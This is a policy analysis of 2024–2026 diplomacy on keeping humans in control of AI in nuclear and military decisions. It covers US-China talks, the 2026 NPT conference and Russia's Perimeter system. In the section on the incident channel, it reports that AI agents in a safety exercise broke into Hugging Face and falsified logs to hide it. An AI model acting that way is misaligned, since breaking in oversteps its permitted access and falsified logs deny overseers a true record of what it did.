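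Xi made a return visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Afterwards both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the White House called the dialogue the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. It also reported that the White House had announced both leaders' agreement to the term. The Chinese release, carried in the state newspaper Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), refers instead to the "China-US AI dialogue".

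The eight outcomes in that release did not include human control. Xi raised it at the White House, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). So in September, China supported human control over AI in general, but the American president had not publicly adopted that position.

### The incident channel

Before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal channel for communicating about risks such as cyberattacks by non-state groups and AI agents that behave in uncontrolled ways, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

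The worry had a precedent. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. If agents from one country did this to a hospital or a power grid in the other, the victims might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A message through the channel could correct the mistake before anyone retaliated.

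The White House document does not set out how the channel will work, which agencies will run it or which incidents should trigger its use, as Arab48 noted. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them.

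The channel could still matter for nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence covers governments' deliberate choice of who decides on a launch. It doesn't help them if an AI system interferes with a warning network without either side intending it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. The two militaries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It is not public whether either arrangement will cover nuclear command.

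Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still saw the talks as a possible confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding between rivals.

### The November round

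Bessent described the plan for November in a speech in New York on the 10th. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. Shi and Liu (2026), who reported on the speech for Xinhua, China's state news agency, in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, described the two countries as still establishing the dialogue.

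Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen, but neither government appears to have published an agenda, a list of participants or any results from a separate session of experts. Bessent's speech shows only what American officials hoped to discuss. The November round may have consisted only of the leaders' own conversation.

### What Bessent announced after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, which he called one of the major achievements of Trump's trip.

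The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes several of his descriptions of the agreement. He said that people "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first of these commitments applies to every military decision that an AI system makes, which could include an air defence system choosing which incoming missile to hit. The others apply only to "major" actions and don't define "major", though a nuclear strike would surely count. Bessent's wording is weaker than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, because he spoke of people being "involved" while Biden and Xi had affirmed "human control", and someone can be involved in a decision without being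 able to stop it. His wording would still be new for everything else, since Biden and Xi asked only for prudence there.

The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on Xinhua, reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, confirmed the following week that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement.

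Trump gave yet another account at a press conference on 20 November, where he said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details, and his wording suggests that the guardrails still had to be negotiated. In Shenzhen he had also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two positions may be compatible, since a deal between two governments is not global regulation, but they make it hard to tell how much he thought he had agreed to.

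| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same point |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Bessent: the two sides will hold talks on AI | The leaders agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A Super Intelligence Dialogue and an incident channel | An AI dialogue and an incident channel; Xi separately called for human control |
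| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent, in an interview: people must be involved in major military actions; Trump: "joint guardrails" to come | Closer coordination on AI risks; AI must always remain under human control |

The omission from the Chinese account does not prove that Bessent was wrong. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that Beijing's readout of the Shenzhen meeting also left out the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls. But China had reasons to keep quiet about those subjects. Xi likes to raise human control of AI in public, so his officials would have had less reason to leave out a specific rule for military decisions if he had accepted one.

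They might have had a military reason. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. A published rule could get in the way of that.

The simplest explanation may be that Xi spoke about human control in general terms, Trump agreed, and Bessent gave the exchange a more definite military meaning than the Chinese side would have. Leaders can also reach an understanding in conversation before their officials write it down. Until one of the governments publishes a text, Bessent's remarks are evidence that the subject came up and that the American side is willing to support such a rule in public, but they are weak evidence that China has accepted one.

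### Did the nuclear sentence lead to the wider ones?

These events could be read as a progression, in which a narrow promise about nuclear weapons led to talks on AI, then to an incident channel and finally to a rule for all major military operations. Sullivan hoped for something like this, saying in Lima that the two countries were "building a foundation" for work on both nuclear risk and AI safety. If one step did lead to the next, a narrow agreement would have value beyond its own terms, because it would open the way to broader ones.

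The broad talks on AI came before the nuclear sentence, with the agreement at Woodside in 2023 and the Geneva meeting in May 2024. The White House itself presented the AI passage of the Lima readout as building on that dialogue. The nuclear sentence was therefore at least partly a product of the broader talks, which does not fit well with the idea that it would provide a foundation for them. Those talks then lapsed under a new president.

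When the talks resumed, different people led them and had different worries. The National Security Council and the State Department had led the American side in 2024. Bessent led it in 2026, and had met Vice Premier He Lifeng to set up a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI threats, as Mint reported. They were concerned about cyberattacks and runaway agents. Advances in AI since 2024 and the incidents of summer 2026 are enough to explain why both governments wanted a channel, and they would probably have wanted one even if Biden and Xi had never discussed nuclear weapons.

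The case for a link to Lima is strongest for the Shenzhen agreement, if there is one. A rule that people must be involved in major military operations is similar in substance to the Lima sentence, and China had already shown it could accept such a statement about its most important weapons. That may have made the next request easier to accept. Bessent did not mention Lima in the remarks that Reuters and Bloomberg quoted, but this is very weak evidence against a link because a member of Trump's cabinet has little reason to credit Biden.

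The nuclear sentence came before the wider statements of 2026, but no available evidence suggests that it caused them, though it may have helped slightly. Anyone proposing a similar promise about another danger, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons, should therefore justify it by what it would do on its own, without counting on it to lead to wider agreements.

A written text could change this assessment, especially if it reused the Lima wording or officials from either side described Lima as their starting point. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

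## Why have Russia and other nuclear-armed states stayed outside, and why did the 2026 NPT conference drop the subject?

Russia says people control its nuclear weapons, but it resists putting this in a joint text with other governments. When the draft text at the 2026 NPT Review Conference endorsed human control, the Russian delegation objected, and the conference president removed the language a day before the conference ended. The conference then failed because of a dispute about Iran.

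The four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty had no part in that negotiation. Pakistan has endorsed the principle elsewhere. India, Israel and North Korea have not, apparently more because of their status and the choice of forum than because they want machines to make launch decisions.

### What Russia says about its own weapons

Russia said in its national report to the 2026 conference that it "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict control by the highest military and political leaders. It called this approach "an absolute constant" amid technological progress. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on the report, quotes the passage.

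The commentator had not seen Russia say this before and found it encouraging. The Russian sentence is in one respect broader than the one Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, because "the field of nuclear weapons" covers more than the decision to use them. But it is also loose, because the passage does not name AI and human involvement could count as "decisive" as long as a person gives the final order, however much software shaped the warning and the advice. Even Perimeter, the Soviet last-resort system, would qualify if officers still had to give the order.

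Russia also describes its current practice but makes no explicit promise about the future, whereas the Trump administration made one in its national report.

### Why Russia objects to shared wording

Russia objected in New York that the reference to human control was unnecessary, according to *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026), a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group of former officials and experts. This is at least consistent with the national report, since a conference has no need to call for human control if it is already an absolute constant in Russia.

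This was probably not the whole reason. The statement that a nuclear war cannot be won is just as obvious, and Russia readily repeats it. Andrey Belousov, the head of the Russian delegation, claimed credit for initiating the joint declaration of January 2022 that contains it.

Belousov explained Russian thinking more fully on 5 May, although he did not mention AI. He argued in his *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2026) that governments cannot consider disarmament measures "separately from the general political-military and strategic context". He accused the three Western nuclear powers of abandoning the 2022 declaration and risking a direct military confrontation. He said that no model for reducing nuclear danger can work until governments deal with the root causes of the conflict. He presumably had the war in Ukraine and the expansion of Western alliances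 in mind.

Russia applies the same reasoning to smaller steps. In its national report, it ruled out working on risk reduction through the group of five nuclear-weapon states, according to *Messages from Moscow*. After the conference, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the conditions for a strategic dialogue were "currently fundamentally lacking", as the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) reported. A joint promise on human control is one of these smaller steps, and if Russia agreed to it, Western governments could present it as a sign that cooperation was still possible while the larger quarrel continued.

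Drafts of the 2026 text apparently combined the call for human control with a call for open discussions about it, which may also have been unwelcome. Russia wrote in its national report that it "does not view transparency in terms of absolute values" and that badly designed openness could increase strategic risks. A government with that view can briefly describe its own procedures, but will be reluctant to let 190 other states ask about them.

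This explanation fits Russia's conduct across the whole agenda, but the objections are so general that it is unclear from them whether the Russian armed forces have a particular project that the wording would restrict. In the same report, Russia said it would continue some measures of restraint, including notifications, communication lines and not aiming missiles at other states in peacetime. Most of these come from older agreements, so Russia might accept a promise on human control as part of a settlement with Washington even while it refuses one from a conference.

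### The four states outside the treaty

India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not negotiate NPT documents. They could have endorsed human control at the REAIM summits on military AI or in the UN General Assembly, and their records in those forums differ.

Pakistan has gone furthest, but its only public support for the nuclear principle is its endorsement of the Seoul Blueprint. The A Coruña Pathways, which it endorsed in 2026, left out the sentence stating that principle. The Blueprint also did not commit Pakistan to anything about its own weapons.

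Under India's published nuclear doctrine of 2003, only the civilian political leadership, acting through the Nuclear Command Authority, may authorise a retaliatory strike. India could therefore probably agree to a sentence keeping the launch decision with humans without changing any procedure, but it stayed out of both the first REAIM document and the Seoul Blueprint. It may be wary of rules drafted by other governments, or want to keep its options open in competition with China and Pakistan. Neither motive would imply a plan to automate a launch.

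India used to store warheads and missiles separately, so people had to bring them together before anyone could fire. Separate storage is a crude safeguard, but it forces a delay and involves many people. SIPRI estimated in its 2026 yearbook, according to an Arms Control Association summary, that India had twelve warheads deployed on missiles in January 2026, up from none a year earlier. As India gives up separate storage for some weapons, more depends on the procedures for giving and checking a launch order.

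Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so a promise to keep people in control of them would amount to an admission. The impersonal Seoul wording would have caused less difficulty, but Israel did not endorse that either.

North Korea comes closest to contradicting the principle. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un sole command, and also provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law refers to a plan decided in advance, so "automatically" may mean that officers have standing orders, somewhat as British submarine commanders have a letter from the prime minister, rather than that a computer fires the missiles. Either way, the policy is designed to produce a launch without a new decision by Kim.

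Other governments would also hesitate to ask North Korea for a promise. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada pressed the 2026 conference to call on North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. Inviting it to join a statement on how to control those weapons would come close to accepting that it has them. North Korea's UN ambassador used the conference to declare that no "external rhetoric" would change the country's status as a nuclear-armed nation, Sethi and Samudra report.

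### The General Assembly resolution of 2025

In autumn 2025 Mexico sponsored a General Assembly resolution that pressed the nuclear-armed states to maintain human control over nuclear command, control and communications. It passed, but RSIS found that every nuclear-armed state had either opposed it or abstained. *Messages from Moscow* describes opposition from Russia and the other nuclear-weapon states. Even the United States, Britain and France, which had made the promise themselves, did not vote for it, nor did China and Pakistan, which had each endorsed some version of the promise. The likeliest explanation, which RSIS gives, is that nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. A government that writes its own promise can choose the scope and decide later what the words mean, whereas a resolution gives states that want to abolish nuclear weapons a text to cite against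 it. The scope may also have mattered, because "command, control and communications" includes the sensors and data links where the American armed forces openly plan to use AI. The votes therefore show that these governments do not want to answer to others for their promise, but they are poor evidence that any of them wants to automate a launch.

### The sentence in the NPT drafts

The 2022 Review Conference adopted nothing because Russia rejected the final document over its references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces occupied. This also prevented the conference from adopting anything delegates might have agreed about human control.

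States without nuclear weapons had reportedly resisted the sentence on human control in the American declaration of 2023, but the subject had more support in 2026. According to Sethi and Samudra, the Non-Aligned Movement (a group of about 120 mostly developing countries), Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea endorsed some version of the language. Cambodia stressed that no government may delegate the launch decision to an automated system.

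The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft early to leave time for bargaining, and revised it four times. The table follows the wording on human control through the five texts. The first and last stages are well documented, but for the middle ones the table relies partly on two comparisons that an unnamed user posted online, both titled *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026). The comparisons are unverified, though their quotations match the official summary and other published accounts at several points.

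| Draft | Human control | AI and other new technology |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 6 May | Effective human control "over nuclear weapons at all times" | Agree on measures against the risks of emerging technologies |
| First revision, 13 May | Human control and involvement over "decisions to employ nuclear weapons" | The same, "in particular artificial intelligence" |
| Second revision, 17 May | "Full and effective" maintenance of the same | AI still named; potential benefits added |
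| Third revision, 21 May | None | "Discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| Final draft, 22 May | None | Discussions on risks and benefits, as before |

If the comparisons are right, the drafters moved the text steadily closer to what the nuclear-weapon states had already said. Control over "decisions to employ" the weapons covers much less than control over them "at all times", which could include how a state stores, moves and targets them. The phrase "control and involvement" comes from the 2022 working paper. The first revision also welcomed the nuclear-weapon states' statements on the subject.

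In the second week, however, several delegations complained that the first draft did too little about AI in nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. They asked for wording that would require the nuclear-weapon states to ensure effective human control over every decision about using nuclear weapons. The first revision named AI, possibly as a concession to them. The second revision then apparently dropped two examples of the danger: interference in command systems, and "entanglement", the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces, which can make an attack on one look like an attack on the other.

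The 21 May draft dropped the whole passage. According to Elbahtimy's analysis, *One Day To Go* (2026), the previous version had called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control", while the new one referred only generically to discussing emerging technologies. Viet had cut the document from 93 operative paragraphs to 45, so many other passages disappeared too.

He also weakened most of what remained on nuclear risk. The earlier draft had urged the nuclear-weapon states to "agree to measures necessary to prevent nuclear war", for example by keeping weapons at the lowest feasible level of alert. The new draft asked them to "explore voluntary measures" and added that no single set of measures suits everyone. Human control was therefore one of several specific requests replaced by a general one.

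### Did Russia alone oppose it?

InDepthNews (2026) reported that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts. The article mentions the deletion of that language together with cuts made only in the final draft, which makes the events seem slightly closer together than they were. The claim about Russia is harder to check because much of the bargaining took place in private.

Part of this explanation is well supported. Sethi and Samudra independently identify Russia as the state that objected, and neither names another. Viet also seems to have given way to Russia on other subjects. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that he removed paragraphs on North Korea and the Zaporizhzhia plant in the final round, apparently because of Russian objections. The conference worked by consensus, so one determined delegation could get a subject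 dropped.

The other four nuclear-weapon states also had less reason to object. By the second revision, the sentence apparently used the Western governments' own vocabulary and covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had accepted human control over that decision in Lima.

But several accounts suggest wider resistance. Flatoff and Kimball, who reported from New York, write that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together "to methodically eliminate" specific commitments from the draft. The commitments they describe are steps to reduce the number and role of nuclear weapons, and they do not list human control among them. Elbahtimy expected the deletion of human control to satisfy "states reluctant to commit to binding constraints on military AI", but did not name those states. All five nuclear-weapon states had also declined to support Mexico's resolution a few months earlier.

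Sethi and Samudra draw the broadest conclusion, inferring that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use open "as a bargaining chip for future negotiations". This goes beyond their evidence, since the only objection they describe is Russia's. It also fits badly with the public promises of the United States, Britain and France, which were made unilaterally and leave those governments little to trade. Russia might conceivably be withholding its signature to win concessions, but no public offer of that kind has emerged.

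Russia was probably the only state to object openly to the sentence, and its objection was probably enough to get it removed. The evidence doesn't show whether any other state wanted it removed, but none insisted on keeping it. On the last day, the American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the final draft, which no longer contained a commitment that the United States had helped write four years earlier.

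### The failure over Iran

The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. The main obstacle was a paragraph stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping criticism of Iran in the document. Iran refused, and also objected that the drafters had left out earlier language on the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball. The final draft still had the paragraph in square brackets, which usually mark text that delegates have not agreed on.

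Viet could have put the text to the conference and made one side block it in public. He chose instead to announce that there was no consensus (Elbahtimy, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, 2026). Other disputes might also have prevented the document's adoption, but human control was no longer one of them.

The dispute over AI therefore did not cause the conference to fail. Even if Russia had let the sentence on human control pass, it would not have been adopted, because the conference rejected the whole document. If Iran and the United States had settled their dispute, the conference would have adopted a text without that sentence. The United Nations' official summary, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), lists human control among the references dropped since the first draft.

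The conference's failure lost other governments a chance to question nuclear-weapon states about human control. Under the third revision of the draft, the next Review Conference would have held a session on each nuclear-weapon state's national report, with written questions from other members in advance. Russia and the United States had both put their commitments on human control in such reports, so other governments could have asked what those commitments covered. The final draft moved the sessions to a "private plenary" and dropped the requirement for interactive discussion, but some opportunity to ask would have remained. The next Review Conference is due in 2031, with preparatory meetings from 2028.

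### A declaration with Russia in November 2026

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won", repeating a statement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made in 1985. It was one of the few strong statements left in the 2026 conference draft, where Viet had moved it up to the first operative paragraph.

The declaration is evidence that Russia will still join the United States and China in a short statement about nuclear weapons when the leaders themselves make it. But the formula is about the consequences of a nuclear war, and a government could repeat it sincerely while giving software a large part in its warning system. It does not commit Putin to human control, which Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, so Russia's position on that still rests on its national report.

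## Which uses of AI does the promise rule out?

Automatic retaliation, in which software launches nuclear weapons once preset conditions are met, is the only use of AI in nuclear command that the promise clearly rules out. Even that depends on which wording a government has accepted, because the 2022 wording excludes it but the sentence that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima might not. Most other uses, such as sorting radar signals or drafting strike plans, are either allowed or open to interpretation by each government.

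### The three wordings compared

In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human control and involvement for actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Read literally, this wording covers what happens before and after a decision, but not the decision itself. The three countries called these decisions "sovereign", and presumably assumed that a political leader would make them.

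The promise Biden and Xi made in Lima calls for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House wording quoted by Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The promise doesn't cover the warnings and advice that come before the decision, or the steps that carry it out.

Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting applies much more broadly, to all major military actions, but sets a weaker requirement. He said people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI being the administration's term for AI. Taken literally, this means the AI makes the decision and a person has some part in it. He also said that no major operation should be "launched" without a person involved, which might allow software to run much of the operation afterwards. His strictest remark was that AI should not be "autonomous for major military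 actions", which would rule out an AI system carrying out a nuclear strike alone.

Some headlines made the agreement sound firmer than this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI in Military Situations* (2026) both refer to human control, but the articles quote Bessent as saying only that people should be involved. TechRadar notes that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

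The table shows how each wording applies to seven uses of AI. None of these governments appears to have published a list of what its promise forbids, so the entries are interpretations of the wording. The entries for the first five uses cover cases where software does the work and a person sees or approves only the result.

| Use of AI | 2022 wording | Lima statement | Shenzhen, as Bessent described it |
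|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning classification: software judges whether a signal is a missile | Unclear: this informs the decision, but confirming a result may not amount to control | Allowed: it comes before the decision | Allowed: a person is involved before any attack |
| Fusion of intelligence: software merges many reports into one picture | Unclear: a government may not regard this step as critical | Allowed: it comes before the decision | Allowed: a person is involved before any attack |
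| Proposed strike options: software drafts the choices | Unclear: the leader chooses, but perhaps nobody has checked what the software left out | Allowed: the leader still decides | Allowed: the leader is involved |
| Targeting: software matches weapons to targets | Unclear: a person may approve the plan without examining the targets | Unclear: "the decision to use" may or may not include what to hit | Allowed: approving the plan is a form of involvement |
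| Transmission of orders: software chooses the route | Unclear: sending the order is critical, but choosing its route may not be | Allowed: it comes after the decision | Allowed: a person has started the operation |
| Automatic retaliation: software launches when preset conditions are met | Excluded: nobody takes part in carrying out the launch | Unclear: switching the system on may count as the decision | Excluded: the AI would be acting autonomously |
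| Delegated launch: an officer decides, with software's help, if the leader is dead or out of contact | Allowed: people control every critical step | Allowed: the officer is human | Allowed: the officer is involved |

The 2022 wording produces so many unclear entries because it covers the most steps. A government would break the 2022 promise if nobody even saw the result of a critical step. The Lima sentence has no such limit, so China could in principle run a warning network without analysts and still keep its promise, as long as Xi made the final decision.

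Every wording of the promise allows delegated launch, because none specifies which human must be in control. A government that fears losing its leader in a first strike can therefore give launch authority to more officers without breaking the promise. This keeps machines out of the decision but increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war.

Another gap concerns steps that raise the readiness of nuclear forces. Pavel Podvig wrote in a 2023 post on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, that in 1980 a duty officer at the US Strategic Air Command could order bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines without waiting for the other command centres. If software gave that order today, it would arguably be neither informing a leader's decision nor executing one. Yet an adversary that saw the bombers preparing to take off might raise the readiness of its own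 forces.

### How two states could use the same words for different practice

The 2022 promise covers "critical" steps but leaves each government to decide which steps those are. According to Podvig's post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, American command centres held a first-level conference on a possible missile launch about 1,500 to 2,000 times a year in 1979 and 1980, and judged fewer than 100 of these events a year to be a potential threat to North America. One government might regard this initial sorting as routine and hand it to software, keeping people only for the remaining cases. Another might consider it critical, since a mistake there affects which events the leader hears about.

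"Involvement" is just as flexible. It can describe two officers examining satellite and radar data separately, or a single officer with thirty seconds to confirm a program's conclusion.

"Control" is just as imprecise. One government could use the word to mean a human on the loop, who can only stop the system, while a rival could use it to mean a person who must approve each step.

These differences could be dangerous in a crisis if one government assumed that the other's procedure was slower and more careful than it was. The promise's meaning may not be settled even within one country. About two and a half years after the United States made its promise, the US think tank CNAS (2025) recommended developing criteria for "exactly how and when to keep humans in the loop" on nuclear-related processes.

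### What is known about Perimeter

The Perimeter system, often called the "Dead Hand", is the hardest real case for all three wordings. The Soviet Union built it to retaliate even if an attack killed the country's leaders. People have to switch it on in advance, but they may be dead or out of contact when it operates. Russia has not accepted any of the three wordings, though it claims "decisive human involvement" in its own nuclear forces.

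Perimeter is known to exist. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in a 2011 interview that it was on combat duty, according to Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*. He said its purpose was to get a retaliation order to launchers that the usual channels could not reach.

According to *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026), the leadership can issue a "preliminary command" when the warning network detects an attack. This command launches nothing but allows a launch order to be transmitted later. Command posts then wait for that order. If a command post loses contact with the leadership and has positive confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on the country's territory, it can issue the order itself. Perimeter's role is to deliver the order, using missiles that broadcast it by radio as they fly over the country. The surviving silo-based missiles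 then launch without any action by their crews.

A launch ordered by officers in the command post is a delegated launch, which all three wordings allow. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 Wired article, described the system as giving one man in a bunker the power to retaliate.

Accounts differ on when the leadership would switch the system on. In the Wired article quoted in Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), a high official switches it on during a crisis. Podvig thinks the preliminary command would normally be given after an attack is detected. If he is right, the leadership would have minutes rather than days to change its mind. Much of the older public account comes from one former officer, Valery Yarynich. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that the Wired author spoke with him at length.

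### Has Russia made Perimeter automatic?

In September 2026, Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* drew new attention to Perimeter, Russia's nuclear retaliation system. The Danish investigators had worked with The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, to study an underground command post at Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. According to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system*, the investigators reviewed about 2.5 million documents and calculated that the project had used about 20,000 tonnes of steel. They also cited an article in which a Russian colonel wrote that the post entered combat duty in 2023.

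Podvig accepts that Russia made a major upgrade to the system but says Russia never deactivated it. Karakaev's interview supports him, because it took place seven years before the most extensive construction began. But for the promise on human control, it matters more whether the system can now retaliate without a person giving the final order.

The evidence that Russia's Perimeter system can launch without a person making the final decision comes mainly from Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who worked on the system and later on its upgrade. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, quotes his claim in a veterans' newspaper that Russia could retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. According to Khodorkovsky, a prominent opponent of the Russian government, a person still makes the final decision in the automated mode, while in the automatic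 mode the launch can go ahead without that decision once someone has activated the system and the conditions are met.

Podvig says this capability already existed in the 1980s. Soviet leaders apparently chose not to use it. In a 1985 memorandum, Oleg Belyakov, a senior Communist Party official responsible for the defence industry, complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had not received enough attention. Under that proposal, the leadership would have switched the system to automatic mode when war seemed close and told the adversary it had done so.

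Podvig's earlier writing seems to conflict with this. In 2006, according to The Insider, he wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". He also described a design in which the command missiles would take off unless ordered to stop. Planners abandoned it because they might have been unable to halt the process. The two accounts fit together best if the automatic capability belongs to the command posts, and Perimeter in the narrow sense only sends the launch order.

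Khalin was describing what the equipment can do, which he should know. No public document shows which mode Russia would use in a war.

### Does switching it on count as human control?

A leader who switches on an automatic system in a crisis has made a decision. He knows the conditions under which it will launch, and could presumably switch it off while he is still in contact with it. In this respect the system resembles the British prime minister's letter to submarine commanders.

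But a submarine commander reads the letter, considers whether it fits the situation and can refuse to fire. Nobody does this in the automatic mode. If human control means the power to make, refuse or stop a decision, automatic retaliation is not under human control, even if a leader chose it beforehand. The system is meant to operate when the leader has lost contact, and by then he no longer has that power. A government could still argue that the system complies with the Lima sentence, which covers only "the decision", because the leader made a decision when he switched it on.

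Podvig doubts that it matters much whether a human takes the final step. He asks whether there is any real difference between an operator deep inside a mountain turning a key when a red light comes on and the light's signal going directly to the launch circuit. He has a point if the operator has strict orders to obey the light and no other information.

People do not always follow such procedures, though. Podvig recounts a case, described by Yarynich, in which the missile forces' command centre issued a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. No one had ordered them to fire, so this is limited evidence about how they would handle a launch order, but an electrical circuit could not have recognised the mistake.

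Podvig is more concerned about automation earlier in the process, when the system assesses warning data and the leadership issues the preliminary command. The Lima sentence does not clearly cover that stage, because a preliminary command does not itself launch weapons. A government could leave the command to software and still claim that people controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons. If the command posts were also in automatic mode, no human decision would follow. The 2022 wording would be much harder to reconcile with this arrangement, because it covers both the warning and the execution.

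Even an automatic version of Perimeter would be hard to trigger with a false radar alarm alone, because it also needs confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions. A president who launched on warning, before any explosions, would be acting on weaker evidence. The promise permits even a hurried decision of this kind, because it requires a human to decide but sets no standard for the evidence.

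Bessent spoke only about AI, while the 2022 and Lima sentences do not mention AI, so the type of technology also matters. Podvig describes Russia's Perimeter system as checking fixed conditions, which does not require machine learning. Russia is not part of the Shenzhen agreement, but if China or the United States built a similar system without AI, Bessent's rule might not apply to it.

### Attacks on another country's warning and command systems

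All three wordings are about how a government runs its own forces. None directly addresses conventional AI systems that could attack or blind another country's NC3, the network behind its launch decisions.

An AI system that plans an air campaign might recommend disabling a communications satellite that guides conventional missiles, without factoring in the satellite's role in nuclear warning. The country that lost the satellite would not know why it was disabled. Its leader would still fully control the launch decision, but would have less information and might suspect that the attacker was preparing a nuclear strike.

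A cyberattack could have the same effect, or could leave the network running with false data. NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, identifies new vulnerabilities in nuclear forces and pays particular attention to AI-enabled attacks on the people responsible for nuclear security. For example, an attacker might use personal data to find officers who could be blackmailed or deceived. This would weaken human control even though people would still formally be in charge.

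In Russia, an attack on communications could also meet one of the conditions under which a command post may act without the country's leaders. That alone would not allow a launch, because the post also needs confirmation of a nuclear attack. But it could remove the leader from the decision to launch.

Bessent's formula comes closest to covering such attacks, because it applies to conventional operations. If disabling a warning satellite counts as a major military action, the formula would require a person to be involved. But an officer could meet that requirement by approving the AI's target list, and the formula would not prohibit the attack. CNAS recommends that the United States use AI in cyber and space to make its own systems more resilient, which would also give an enemy less reason to attack them.

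### Does the promise forbid only what nobody wanted?

Critics can point out that the table excludes little beyond an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, which Perry World House noted was relatively easy for governments to disavow. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues more broadly that politics, more than law, keeps AI out of the launch decision. It argues that AI will not take over that decision, with or without a promise, because nuclear use will always be a matter of politics and war. Podvig adds in his 2023 post that leaders already depend on computer-processed information, and that keeping a person in the loop "does not really guarantee anything".

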